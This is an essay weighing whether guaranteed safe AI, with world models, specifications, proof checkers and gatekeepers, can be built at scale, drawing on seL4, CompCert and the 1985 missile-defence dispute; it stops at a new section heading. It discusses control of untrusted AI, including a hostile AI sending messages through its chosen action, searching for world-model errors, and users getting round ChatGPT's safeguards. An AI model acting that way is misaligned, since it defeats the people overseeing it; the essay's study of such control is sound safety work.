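# Can provably safe AI be built at scale? The evidence from large specification-first software projects

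## What the proposals would require someone to build

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for controlling advanced AI systems with mathematical proof. Such a system acts only when a checking procedure can show that the risk of harm stays under a fixed limit. The procedure works from a mathematical model of the world and a written statement of which outcomes are acceptable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name for several research agendas that its seventeen authors had pursued more or less separately.

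Whether engineers can build provably safe AI at a useful scale is still an open question. The proposals require a good deal of specification before the AI does anything, and critics object that software projects that began with large specifications have often failed. Supporters point to the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler, which both have machine-checked proofs of correctness. Whether those failures or these two successes are the better guide depends on what exactly the proposals would require someone to build.

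AI developers judge safety mostly by testing, which can reveal faults but can't show that none remain. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of release. They take civil engineering as a better model. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Co-author Ben Goldhaber described the AI equivalent in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. It would be an AI system that makes plans for power infrastructure, with a verified one-in-a-million chance that a plan leaves the agreed tolerances.

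### Formal verification in miniature

Formal verification means proving, by machine-checked mathematics, that a program or design meets a specification in every case its model covers. Testing only samples those cases. Trying every pair of 32-bit numbers on an addition routine would take about 585 years at a billion pairs a second, whereas a proof covers every pair. Engineers often write such proofs in a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. Finding a proof can take years, but checking one takes little computation, and the checker can be simple. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites a checker for the Metamath proof language that is 300 lines of Python. People can therefore rely on a proof without trusting whoever found it. This makes the method attractive for AI, because a simple program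 can check a proof written by a system that no one understands.

Proofs about large programs are usually built in layers. An abstract description sets out what the system may do, and more detailed ones, down to the code itself, set out how. A refinement is a proof that the abstract description allows every behaviour of a more detailed one. People can then reason about the short description and apply many of the results to the code. The trusted base is everything outside the proof that must be right for the proof to mean what people take it to mean: the checker, the models and the top-level statement. Better AI provers do not remove the need to trust these parts. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as proof search scales up, and people have to read and judge those for themselves.

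A water tank is enough to show how the pieces fit. Let x be the water level. At each step the level becomes

x + u − d

where the inflow u lies between 0 and 2 and the outflow d lies between 0 and 1. The tank must never rise above 10, so the requirement is x ≤ 10. The controller closes the inlet, setting u = 0, whenever x > 8.

Suppose the level x is at or below 10 at some step. If x is above 8, the inlet is closed and the next level is x − d, which is at most x and so at most 10. If x is 8 or less, the next level is at most 8 + 2 − 0 = 10. The next level is within the limit in both cases, so by induction a level that starts at or below 10 never exceeds it.

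The equation, the two ranges and the starting level make up the world model. The inequality x ≤ 10 is the safety specification, the rule about the inlet is the controller, and the two-case argument is the proof. The verifier would be a program that checks the proof.

The proof needed only a range for the outflow, not a prediction or a probability. The model allows negative water levels, which are impossible in a real tank, but the proof still holds because it also covers the real behaviours. However, it assumes that the controller knows x exactly. If the gauge reads half a unit low, the inlet stays open at a true level of 8.5, and the tank can reach 10.5. The proof contains no mistake, but the model left out the gauge. Lowering the cut-off to 7.5 fixes the design. This kind of mismatch between a formal model and the real machine or world is called a model gap. The specification also has a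 gap, because a controller that never opens the inlet satisfies x ≤ 10 but leaves the town without water.

### The framework and its levels

Dalrymple and colleagues generalise these pieces. In their formal definition a policy π maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system observes. A specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range. If ψ measures the probability of harm, the guarantee has the form

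probability of harm under π, according to m ≤ ε

for some stated ε, such as one in a million.

The world model returns a set of distributions because some uncertainties, such as the tank's outflow, can't sensibly be given a probability. The paper suggests the same treatment for people, whose behaviour no one can model both legibly and accurately. The model would permit a whole class of behaviours, and the specification would have to hold for each. Nora Ammann, another co-author, defends the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* with the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. Such a prediction can be true without being exact, which is enough for a safety bound. This is called a sound over-approximation. The drawback is that a very cautious model may rule out nearly everything useful, because almost any action does harm in some permitted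 future.

Under the definition, the specification should also encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation, and the world model should cover all future effects of the system that are relevant to the specification. Covering those effects is easy for a tank, but for an AI system that advises millions of people it requires a research programme of its own.

Everything in the bound is relative to m, and the paper includes a calculation showing how errors in m weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At one step a minute for a year (n = 525,600), an error rate of one in a million per step supports only a 59% assurance for the year. To reach 99.95%, the rate has to fall to one in a billion.

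The authors grade each way of supplying a component by how much safety it would provide if it worked, without considering how difficult it is or how likely it is to succeed.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of a pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
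| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Test templates with random contents |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical law | Logic at the top, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated search for failures from outside the system |
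| 5 | None needed; the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts written by AI, all audited by humans | The same search, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Inference that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what a finite run has missed |
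| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Once an engineer has audited its equation, the tank has a level 3 world model, a level 3 specification and a level 10 proof. Most of the gap between the tank and a general system is in the specification, because "the level stays below 10" is a limited property, while "nobody comes to harm" is a comprehensive one. In the paper's appendix, an event causes harm if it brings about an outcome worse than some default, and an alternative event would have brought about a better one. To apply this definition, someone must supply a causal model of the situation, a utility for each outcome and a default for each context. The authors concede that doing so inside a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

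The paper requires a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees, but its definition of guaranteed safety also allows estimates that converge on the truth only with unlimited computing time. A system could therefore count as guaranteed safe with no proof of any bound at the moment it acts. The seL4 and CompCert proofs are complete, so evidence from those projects has little bearing on this weaker kind of guarantee.

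### The gatekeeper

The tank's controller was a fixed rule that someone proved safe in advance. Suppose an AI system chooses the inflow instead, by a method nobody can inspect. A gatekeeper is a deployment design in which the AI's proposed actions run only if they pass the verifier. Here the gatekeeper would compute x + u, the worst-case level, reached if nothing flows out. If the result is 10 or less, the proposal goes through. Otherwise the gatekeeper closes the inlet. The tank cannot overflow whatever the AI proposes, because the level cannot rise with the inlet closed. The design is also less restrictive than the old rule, since it permits an inflow of 1 at level 9. The proof needs to cover only the gatekeeper, not the AI.

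Dalrymple (2024), in an earlier plan also called *Safeguarded AI*, turned the idea into an engineering design, which the British research agency ARIA took up as a funded programme. Frontier AI models help human experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and teams of people audit it because every later proof assumes it is true. The specification can be counterfactual. For example, it can limit the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. Other AI models search for proofs and attach a certificate to each, which a simple, formally verified checker can accept or reject. Further training turns a powerful model into a controller that is easier to verify. At run time, a monitor compares incoming data with the mathematical model's predictions.

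When verification fails, control passes to a backup policy that performs less well but is safe in more situations. In the arrangement Ammann describes in his reply to critics, the verifier has to show only that the system will stay, over the next couple of steps, within the region from which the backup can still recover. If the prediction leaves that region, the backup takes control. This requires a much smaller proof than showing that the advanced controller is safe for all time, but it assumes that a safe fallback exists, such as closing the tank's inlet. A car at motorway speed can't be made safe by switching it off, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that such systems need a backup that can bring them to a safe state.

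Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom the group had invited to co-author the 2024 paper, commented under Ammann's reply that run-time monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. He seems to overlook that the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, which is what the monitor checks. But he is right that a design with a monitor and a backup provides less assurance than the word "guaranteed" suggests.

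A gate also leaves the AI some choice. At level 5 it allows every inflow from 0 to 2, so a hostile system could send a message through the value it picks. Ammann proposes requiring proof that a solution is both correct and the only one. The AI can then only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few engineering problems have exactly one acceptable solution, and she allows for a weaker rule that limits how much information the choice can carry.

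### Proof down to the hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro had made a stronger proposal the year before. They want every powerful machine to run only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that running it satisfies certain specifications. The idea comes from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Hardware would check the proof before running the program. The same rule would extend, through what they call provable contracts, to drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories, so that a terrorist with a capable AI would be blocked at each stage of making a virus. Higher-level contracts would control changes to the rules. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described the aim as making harm impossible according to the laws of physics.

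In this scheme, most of the powerful deployed programs would not be neural networks, which the two authors consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover the algorithms, and other AI tools would extract what the networks had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. People would keep control of the specification, with help from AI. AI would be allowed to write the code and the proof, but never the proof checker.

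The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI", AGI being AI with general abilities at or beyond the human level. The argument for "only" starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, that any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property of a computer system has no proof, some sequence of events violates it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may well find that sequence. The argument is sound for a system that someone has fully described in formal terms. But it doesn't limit how long the proof might be, and it doesn't produce the formal description of a DNA synthesiser or of the people who operate it. Even when a proof exists, being able to write it is most of the engineering problem.

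### How much a simple specification leaves out

Tegmark and Omohundro remark that it is quite easy to write a formal specification by which no one can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. A much humbler case suggests caution. Gernot Heiser, a computer scientist who works on seL4, takes the example of a function that sorts a list of whole numbers in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on his blog microkerneldude. He lists what a specification would have to require of the output:

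1. It is a list of whole numbers.
2. It has the same length as the input.
3. No element is smaller than the one before it.
4. Every element also occurs in the input.
5. Every number occurs exactly as often as it does in the input.

Given the list [1, 0, 1], the function should return [0, 1, 1]. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies condition 1. Adding condition 2 rules out that program, but not one that returns its input unchanged. Condition 3 rules that out, but still allows a program that ignores the input values and returns [0, 1, 2]. Condition 4 rules out that output but allows [0, 0, 1], which has lost a 1 and gained a 0. Only condition 5 rules out this last error, and Heiser declines to write it even semi-formally, "as I'm sure I'd stuff it up".

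A proof assistant would correctly certify that each of these wrong programs satisfies its specification. The problem is the specification gap, the difference between what the specification requires and what people wanted. Sorting is an easy case because everyone agrees on the right answer and can quickly spot a wrong one. For the login example, someone would have to decide whether a password-reset link counts as a credential and whether reading a stolen disk counts as access. For "harm", there may be no agreed answer to compare the specification with.

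People in this debate use "specification-first" for two practices, both of which fix what a system must do before anyone builds most of it. In the first, the specification is a requirements document in ordinary language, sometimes thousands of pages long. No machine can check it, and two clauses can contradict each other for years before a programmer notices. In the second, the specification is mathematics, and a machine can check the design or code against it. Most of the famous failures that critics cite come from the first practice, while seL4 and CompCert come from the second.

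The failures are still partly relevant to the proposals. A formal specification usually starts as someone's prose account of what they need, and the machine cannot check the translation. Guaranteed safe AI includes this step, because its specifications are supposed to record what a society has decided, after deliberation, about acceptable risk. A project could have flawless proofs and still build the wrong thing, which is how requirements projects fail.

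### Three sizes of proposal

Much of the disagreement comes from one name covering undertakings of very different size.

The smallest system proposed is a verified software component. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that translates programs from C into Rust, with a proof that the new program does the same as the old one. The world model here consists of conditions on the program's inputs and a list of what an attacker can do. Tegmark (2025), in a later talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, has moved towards this size by proposing that powerful neural networks write formally verified code instead of being deployed directly. Ammann's 2026 plan likewise focuses first on cybersecurity.

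The next case is a gatekeeper for one bounded physical domain, such as a power grid, a telephone network or a self-driving car within specified traffic scenarios. The tank is a toy example of such a domain. Here the model has to describe equipment, weather and some human behaviour. Dalrymple looks for domains where scientists already understand the phenomena and small disturbances do not make predictions unreliable, so that the difficulty is mainly the number of interacting parts.

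The largest system would be a gatekeeper for general AI acting in the open world. Some of the 2024 paper's examples are this large, including an AI that designs interventions to stabilise the climate without harming ecosystems. Kolly and Segerie's 2023 post, *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, describes an early version of Dalrymple's plan. AI systems just short of AGI would build a detailed simulation of the world, and people would then train and verify a powerful AI inside it. The plan assumes that such a simulation can be accurate enough without being impossibly expensive to run. Dalrymple thought the project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. The plan also assumes that a modest list of prohibitions would be enough, much as keeping sound below 80 decibels protects a listener's hearing without any theory of music. One commenter called the cost comparison very implausible,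 and another asked whether the world model would have to contain every undiscovered software flaw that the AI might exploit. A later reviewer of the plan on the same site was mainly worried that it had no prototype.

How much a proposal requires someone to build depends as much on the specification as on the machine. A DNA synthesiser that must refuse every sequence on a fixed list of pathogens needs little more than a verified component. If it must refuse any sequence that could contribute to a harmful organism, the verifier needs a model of how molecular structure leads to disease, and biology does not yet have a complete one.

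Hatfield-Dodds's main complaint is that advocates switch between proposals of different sizes. In a comment under Ammann's reply, he writes that they describe the method as suited to closed and well-understood domains, which excludes natural language, when they discuss feasibility, but as something current or near-future AI urgently needs when they argue for its importance. He adds that these inconsistent claims often come from different people. Ammann does not claim that the approach will certainly succeed or that it answers every risk from AI, only that it deserves serious investment. That position is defensible, but much weaker than calling the approach "the only path". A success with a compiler or a kernel is direct evidence for the smallest size of proposal. Anyone who wants to use it as evidence for the larger ones has to explain what happens when the specification must describe people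 and physical surroundings as well as code.

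## Arguments from theory: what a proof can and cannot cover

Some critics think no amount of engineering could extend the method from compilers to the open world. They cite limits in logic, or the difference between a proof and a physical machine. If one of these arguments held against proposals of every size, the record of past projects would hardly matter.

### Undecidability

In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. The theorem applies to "never performs a forbidden action" but not to "contains fewer than 100 instructions", which is a property of the program's text that an algorithm can check by counting.

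No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever perform a forbidden action. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Given any harmless program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q and then performs the forbidden action. The new program is unsafe exactly when Q stops, so a perfect safety checker could also determine whether any such Q stops, which Turing's result rules out.

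Alfonseca and colleagues used this construction to argue that no one could contain a superintelligent AI. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Likewise, engineers need to verify only the program they have built, and they can design it with verification in mind. Alfonseca and colleagues had assumed that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs as subroutines, but its builders need not allow that. Omohundro gives the same reply, and Melo, Máximo and colleagues turn it into a design principle in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). Builders can combine a finite set of operations with proofs into infinitely many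 systems with proofs. Melo and colleagues would also require every system to halt.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no verifier for a sufficiently expressive AI can be sound, complete, and tractable. A verifier is sound if it never passes an unsafe system, complete if it passes every safe one, and tractable if it answers in reasonable time. Requiring the machine to be finite doesn't help much, because an exhaustive search can still take impossibly long. Chess has only about 10⁴⁴ positions, but no computer will ever go through them all. And no algorithm can check a property across all finite machines at once.

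A gatekeeper can still work despite this result if it gives up completeness. It also has only one machine to check unless the AI can change itself into other machines, so much of the argument depends on self-modification. Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as a rule that converts each program into its successor, and proves that for some rules no algorithm can always determine whether the change preserves a program's safety status. The paper concludes that knowing the present version is safe gives no general way to predict whether the next one will be. If so, a safety certificate could last only for a system that has stopped changing its behaviour.

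That conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, as the paper's own example shows. In the example, a program is safe if it gives an answer on every input, and the modification deletes every answer except the one for input 0. If we know that the present version is safe, we therefore know that the next one is not. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether the present version is safe. Other modification rules would support the paper's conclusion, such as one that lets an AI replace itself with any program. But builders can let the system install a new version only when a proof comes with it. Gumbau Mezquita rightly counts that as a loss of generality, but the proposals openly accept it.

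*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) gives a different impossibility result, that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume that it is safe. An AGI must be able to solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. Suppose system A judges whether programs stop, and program G runs A on G's own code. G loops forever if A outputs "it stops", and stops otherwise. If A is safe, it can never output "it stops", because that would be false. G therefore stops, and anyone who trusts A can prove this in two lines, but A must decline to answer.

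The mathematics is sound, but the limitation it proves matters little in practice. Failing to answer one contrived question about itself is enough to disqualify A as AGI, and a power-grid controller doesn't need to answer such a question. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that looser definitions could serve in many applications.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) measures some of what is lost when a gatekeeper rejects programs it cannot prove harmless. The gatekeeper reads programs written by an AI and admits one only on evidence that a machine can check. Watching a program run can confirm a violation, but it can't confirm that the program will never commit one. For example, a program might check the even numbers from 4 upwards and open a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. This program is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is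 true, so certifying it would prove the conjecture. Every sound gatekeeper also rejects a harmless program about as long as the gatekeeper itself, which opens the safe only if that gatekeeper certifies it.

A time limit makes every such question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in a sandbox until time is up. But for some programs, a checker that is always right must work for about as long as the program would run. A faster checker must sometimes abstain to avoid making errors. The gatekeeper can still have a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The Linux kernel already works this way with small extension programs. Its verifier accepts those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, and programmers rewrite their code until it passes.

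Pérez-Acle checked every possible machine of a very small kind to measure how many acceptable machines a crude list rejects. The rule "no forbidden action anywhere in the machine" admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For secrecy, the rule "publish nothing" admitted 35.3% at three states and 10.9% at five. Better methods recover much of this loss. On all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions, they certified 98.2% for safety, but for secrecy only 42.6% of the programs whose status he could settle.

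These programs are tiny, and most of them do nothing useful. Useful software could be rejected at a higher rate, because it often has to contain the dangerous operation. For example, a grid controller that can never open a circuit breaker is safe but useless. But an AI whose goal is to get its programs run has a reason to write provable ones, while random programs are not written with proof in mind. Undecidability therefore leaves guaranteed safe AI possible at every size, but some actions will be rejected, and no theorem determines how many.

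### Proofs and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in 1988, in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. An algorithm is an abstract object that people can prove theorems about, whereas a running program is a physical process in a particular machine. A proof can show what the program will do if the machine carries out its instructions as the axioms state, but only observation can show whether the machine does so. Fetzer therefore argued that no one could conclusively verify a running program.

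Ten computer scientists answered in a letter that called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused Fetzer of distorting the purpose of verification. Their anger is understandable, but his logical point stands, and today's advocates accept it when they say that every bound is relative to a model. His argument does not include any measure of how often machines depart from their axioms. A processor follows its instruction set billions of times a second, usually for years, so a proof that assumes this is worth having, but no one has a comparable set of axioms for a human body.

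Andrew Dickson made that contrast the centre of a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He predicts five limits on what the method will deliver in the near term:

1. No strong guarantees about behaviour in the physical world, only about rough approximations of it over short periods.
2. No guarantees against threats that are hard to model, which include most of the serious ones.
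3. No data on starting conditions good enough for precise predictions.
4. No major help from AI with these problems before superintelligence, which would be too late.
5. No proof about a deployed machine that people can rely on without continuous physical inspection.

Dickson illustrates the first with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of certain internal faults. Their proof did not cover the parachute, the atmosphere or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have made a worthwhile cut in the failure rate, from 50% to about 40%.

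DNA synthesis is his main example of a threat too complex to model. He argues that proving a sequence harmless would require simulating a virus inside a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell, of about two billion atoms, for 20 minutes, while a human body has some 36 trillion cells.

In a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark wanted a biosafety board to list the permitted sequences, and never proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe. The proof would show that the machine makes only sequences on the list. It would then need no biology, but the guarantee would be only as good as the board's judgement, and a researcher with a new sequence would have to wait for the board.

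Ammann defends a more ambitious version. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could take each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and model whether the pair would let the virus in. Each model would need to cover only a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, rather than a whole body. Such a test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that the full scheme is too hard for present capabilities. The smaller model makes the problem more tractable partly because it proves less. A proof about viral entry would not cover the possibility Dickson had mentioned, that someone might use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells.

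On starting conditions the advocates have the better of the argument. Dickson cites a project that mapped a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. But a bound doesn't always need precise data. Omohundro's example is a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k. If no energy enters, the total energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes, so the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. Anyone who knows an upper limit on the starting energy can bound the motion for all time without simulating any of it. Another commenter doubted that complex neural networks have such neat simplifications. Omohundro largely agreed, and would put the constraints on what an intelligent system may do instead of predicting it.

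Dickson's fourth limit is a forecast about AI. He already granted that AI would help find proofs, so better provers do not refute the forecast. The open question is whether AI can help people write models and specifications they can trust. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and generate counterexamples for experts to judge, and does not think this requires superintelligence.

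The fifth limit is that a proof can't show a buyer that the machine they receive is the one it describes. A cryptographic signature can tie a certificate to a device, as Ammann suggests. But someone still has to make sure that the factory built the device as described and that nobody has altered it since, so the supply chain becomes part of the trusted base.

Several commenters objected that Dickson was attacking a stronger proposal than the one actually made. Agustin_Martinez_Suñe pointed out that the 2024 framework requires a quantified limit on the probability of harm, not a failure rate of zero, and that it allows weaker verifiers than formal proof. Dickson replied that only a probability very close to zero matters against an adversary, since a DNA machine that makes a pathogen 1% of the time is no use to anyone. He also suspected that a proof with 50% confidence would need almost as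 detailed a model as one with near certainty.

Dickson passed over the permitted-list version, which is the easiest to defend. But others had proposed the strong version. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote of making harm provably impossible, and Dalrymple and colleagues proposed bounding the risk of harmful applications for individual sequences, which requires biology.

Even when a program interacts only with other software, its environment can be too open to model. One participant in the debate under Dickson's essay asked how anyone would prove that a program never triggers an unknown flaw in somebody else's database server through a series of requests that each look innocent. Proving that a program resists attack requires a model of that program, but proving that it endangers nothing else also requires a model of everything it can reach.

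### Moving the problem into the world model

Hatfield-Dodds develops the objection in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He does not oppose formal tools in general, and he maintained Hypothesis, a program-testing library with about a million users. His first argument is that even a small language model has far too many weights for verification tools to handle. Ammann and Omohundro agree, so they put the proof in a gatekeeper and leave the AI unverified.

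His second argument is harder to answer. He says a proof that a system is safe according to a world model has "just moved [the original problem] around a bit", because someone must now show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't.

Moving a problem can still be progress if that makes it easier to solve. People who distrust each other can all inspect a world model written in mathematics, which they cannot do with a neural network's weights. Ammann adds that developers could reuse one model of a power grid with each new AI system instead of building a new one each time. Both advantages depend on the model being small enough for people to understand. That seems plausible for a power grid, but a model of everything a general AI might affect could be as hard to check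 as the AI itself.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that explicit software will lose to machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. This is a stronger objection to extracting what neural networks have learned and rewriting it as verified code than to using a gatekeeper, where the neural network still makes the proposals. Omohundro claims that an AI which accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved just as well. But many problems have no formal statement, which is why Ammann excludes chatbots. One commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used such AI only where they could verify the answer, and nobody in the discussion offered a number.

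Hatfield-Dodds thinks that AI confined to answering questions would not stay confined. Anyone can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and passing the answer to a robot. A proof about the AI doesn't prevent this. Preventing it would require control over the robot or the computing hardware, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that run only proved code.

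### How model error adds up

The (1 − ε)ⁿ calculation of Dalrymple and colleagues applies to a policy proved safe outright, but a similar bound covers proofs that leave some probability of harm. Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm over T steps is at most p under the model. Suppose also that, in every situation the system could reach, the model's distribution for the next step differs from the real one by at most ε in total variation, meaning that the two probabilities of any event differ by at most ε.

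Now imagine replacing the model by the world one step at a time. Process 0 follows the model throughout. Process 1 follows the world for the first step and the model afterwards, and so on up to process T, which is the real world. Each process differs from the one before it in a single step, so its probability of harm can be higher by at most ε. After T replacements,

probability of harm in the world ≤ p + Tε.

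With p = 10⁻⁶, ε = 10⁻⁵ and T = 10,000, the bound is 0.000001 + 0.1, or about 0.1, so a proven risk of one in a million supports an assurance of only about one in ten. The actual risk can be nearly that high. If the world contains a catastrophe that the model leaves out, and it has a probability of 10⁻⁵ at each step, the chance that it occurs within 10,000 steps is about 9.5%.

To bring the second term down to one in a million, ε would have to be 10⁻¹⁰. Testing can hardly establish a figure that small. To show with 95% confidence that even one kind of event has a probability below 10⁻¹⁰ per step, engineers would need about 30 billion independent trials without seeing it. They would also have to test the right situations, because the bound holds only if ε holds everywhere the system might go. A capable AI that searches for actions that look safe in the model may well find those where the model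 is wrong.

Verifying a couple of steps at a time makes each proof easier, but the errors from successive periods still add up over the life of the system. A run-time monitor can stop this accumulation if it detects a departure from the model while the backup can still recover, but it doesn't help when the first sign of an error is the accident itself.

Total variation is also a poor measure for many physical systems. If a model predicts that a valve will be at exactly 7.50 and it is at 7.51, the two distributions have no outcome in common and ε is 1. A sound over-approximation, like the range for the tank's outflow, avoids this. If the real distribution always lies inside the set that the model permits, the proof covers it and the probability of harm stays at or below p, with no Tε to add. If the set sometimes fails to contain the real distribution, the probability of that failure replaces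 ε in the sum. Widening the set makes failure rarer but rules out more actions.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give a rule with which one can calculate the cost. Their rule for following another car assumes the worst within stated limits: the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the one behind accelerates during its response time and then brakes gently. The safe gap is

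vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

where v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a the rear car's greatest acceleration, b its gentlest braking and B the front car's hardest braking. Let both cars travel at 25 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The gap comes to about 58 metres. If the car in front can in fact brake at 10, a gap of 58 metres is too short and the proof no longer applies. Allowing for 10 raises the gap to 66 metres, and allowing for a car that stops dead, as if it had hit a wall, raises it to 97. Each assumption the designers drop takes up road, and on a busy motorway other drivers will move into a 97-metre gap.

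David Manheim uses self-driving cars to answer the sceptics in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*. One critic replied that provably safe driving rules could permit reckless driving near pedestrians if the assumptions about pedestrians were wrong. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, suggested calling the whole field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring its progress by how far people can reduce the assumptions. He also warned that assumptions become less reliable over time, and that the biggest threat to a deployed system is often budget cuts or staff turnover in the organisation that maintains it.

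For a narrow task, engineers can sometimes quantify the part of a safety argument that they cannot prove. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes work by Sayan Mitra and his collaborators on vehicles that use neural networks. They prove that the vehicle is safe as long as the network's error stays within certain bounds, then give a statistical guarantee of how reliably the network meets those bounds. The aerospace company Sierra Nevada has tested the method on landing a drone on an aircraft carrier. The statistical guarantee holds only in conditions like those in which the engineers measured the error.

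### The missile-defence dispute

Computer scientists had a very similar argument in 1985 over the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles. Its software would have had to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and assign weapons to targets within minutes. David Parnas, who had spent years helping the US Navy write precise software specifications, resigned from the advisory panel on the project's computing and gave his reasons in a set of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

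Parnas argued that no one could know the requirements in advance, since they depended on weapons and decoys that the Soviet Union had yet to design and would keep secret. The enemy would also attack the system itself, so the software would have to work with unpredictable parts of the system missing. Large programs become reliable through use and repair, he pointed out, but the first realistic test of this one would be a nuclear war, too short for anyone to correct a mistake. Formal proof would not help, because nobody could write the specification, and nobody knew how to prove programs correct despite unknown hardware failures and faulty input.

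The panel he had left disagreed. In its Eastport report of December 1985, it found the software feasible if designers chose the system's structure to suit it. The panel criticised the military's contractors for planning the weapons first and leaving the software for later. It recommended many loosely coordinated battle groups in place of one tightly controlled system, so that engineers could test each group and infer how the whole would behave. Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories told the Senate that comparable systems on the ground, notably the telephone network, had already demonstrated most of the essential features. Other supporters said that the shield needn't be perfect, since even one that let some missiles through would make an attacker less sure of success.

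Like Omohundro's reply to Rice's theorem, the Eastport reply is to choose a design that people can check. It has some force, but designers who break the system up still don't know what the enemy's decoys will be like, and groups that run the same program can all fail in the same way. The telephone network grew over decades of daily use, while engineers repaired it and no one attacked it. Parnas answered the leaky shield argument by saying that a country that couldn't trust its defence would keep building missiles. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment took a view closer to his, judging that there might be a significant probability of catastrophic failure the first time the system faced a real attack. The United States gave up the original plan in the early 1990s, so no one ever built the software.

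A gatekeeper for general AI in the open world faces all three of Parnas's difficulties. Nobody can list in advance the harms it must prevent, the AI may work against it, and no trial can safely reproduce the worst case. A verified compiler has none of these problems to the same degree, and a gatekeeper for a power grid has them only in part. But missile defence, unlike most gatekeepers, had no safe way to do nothing, because any warhead it did not shoot at would land. A gatekeeper that rejects an AI's plan for the grid can leave the existing controls running, and engineers can test the gatekeeper for months on plans that nobody carries out.

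## Project statistics, controlled comparisons and surveys

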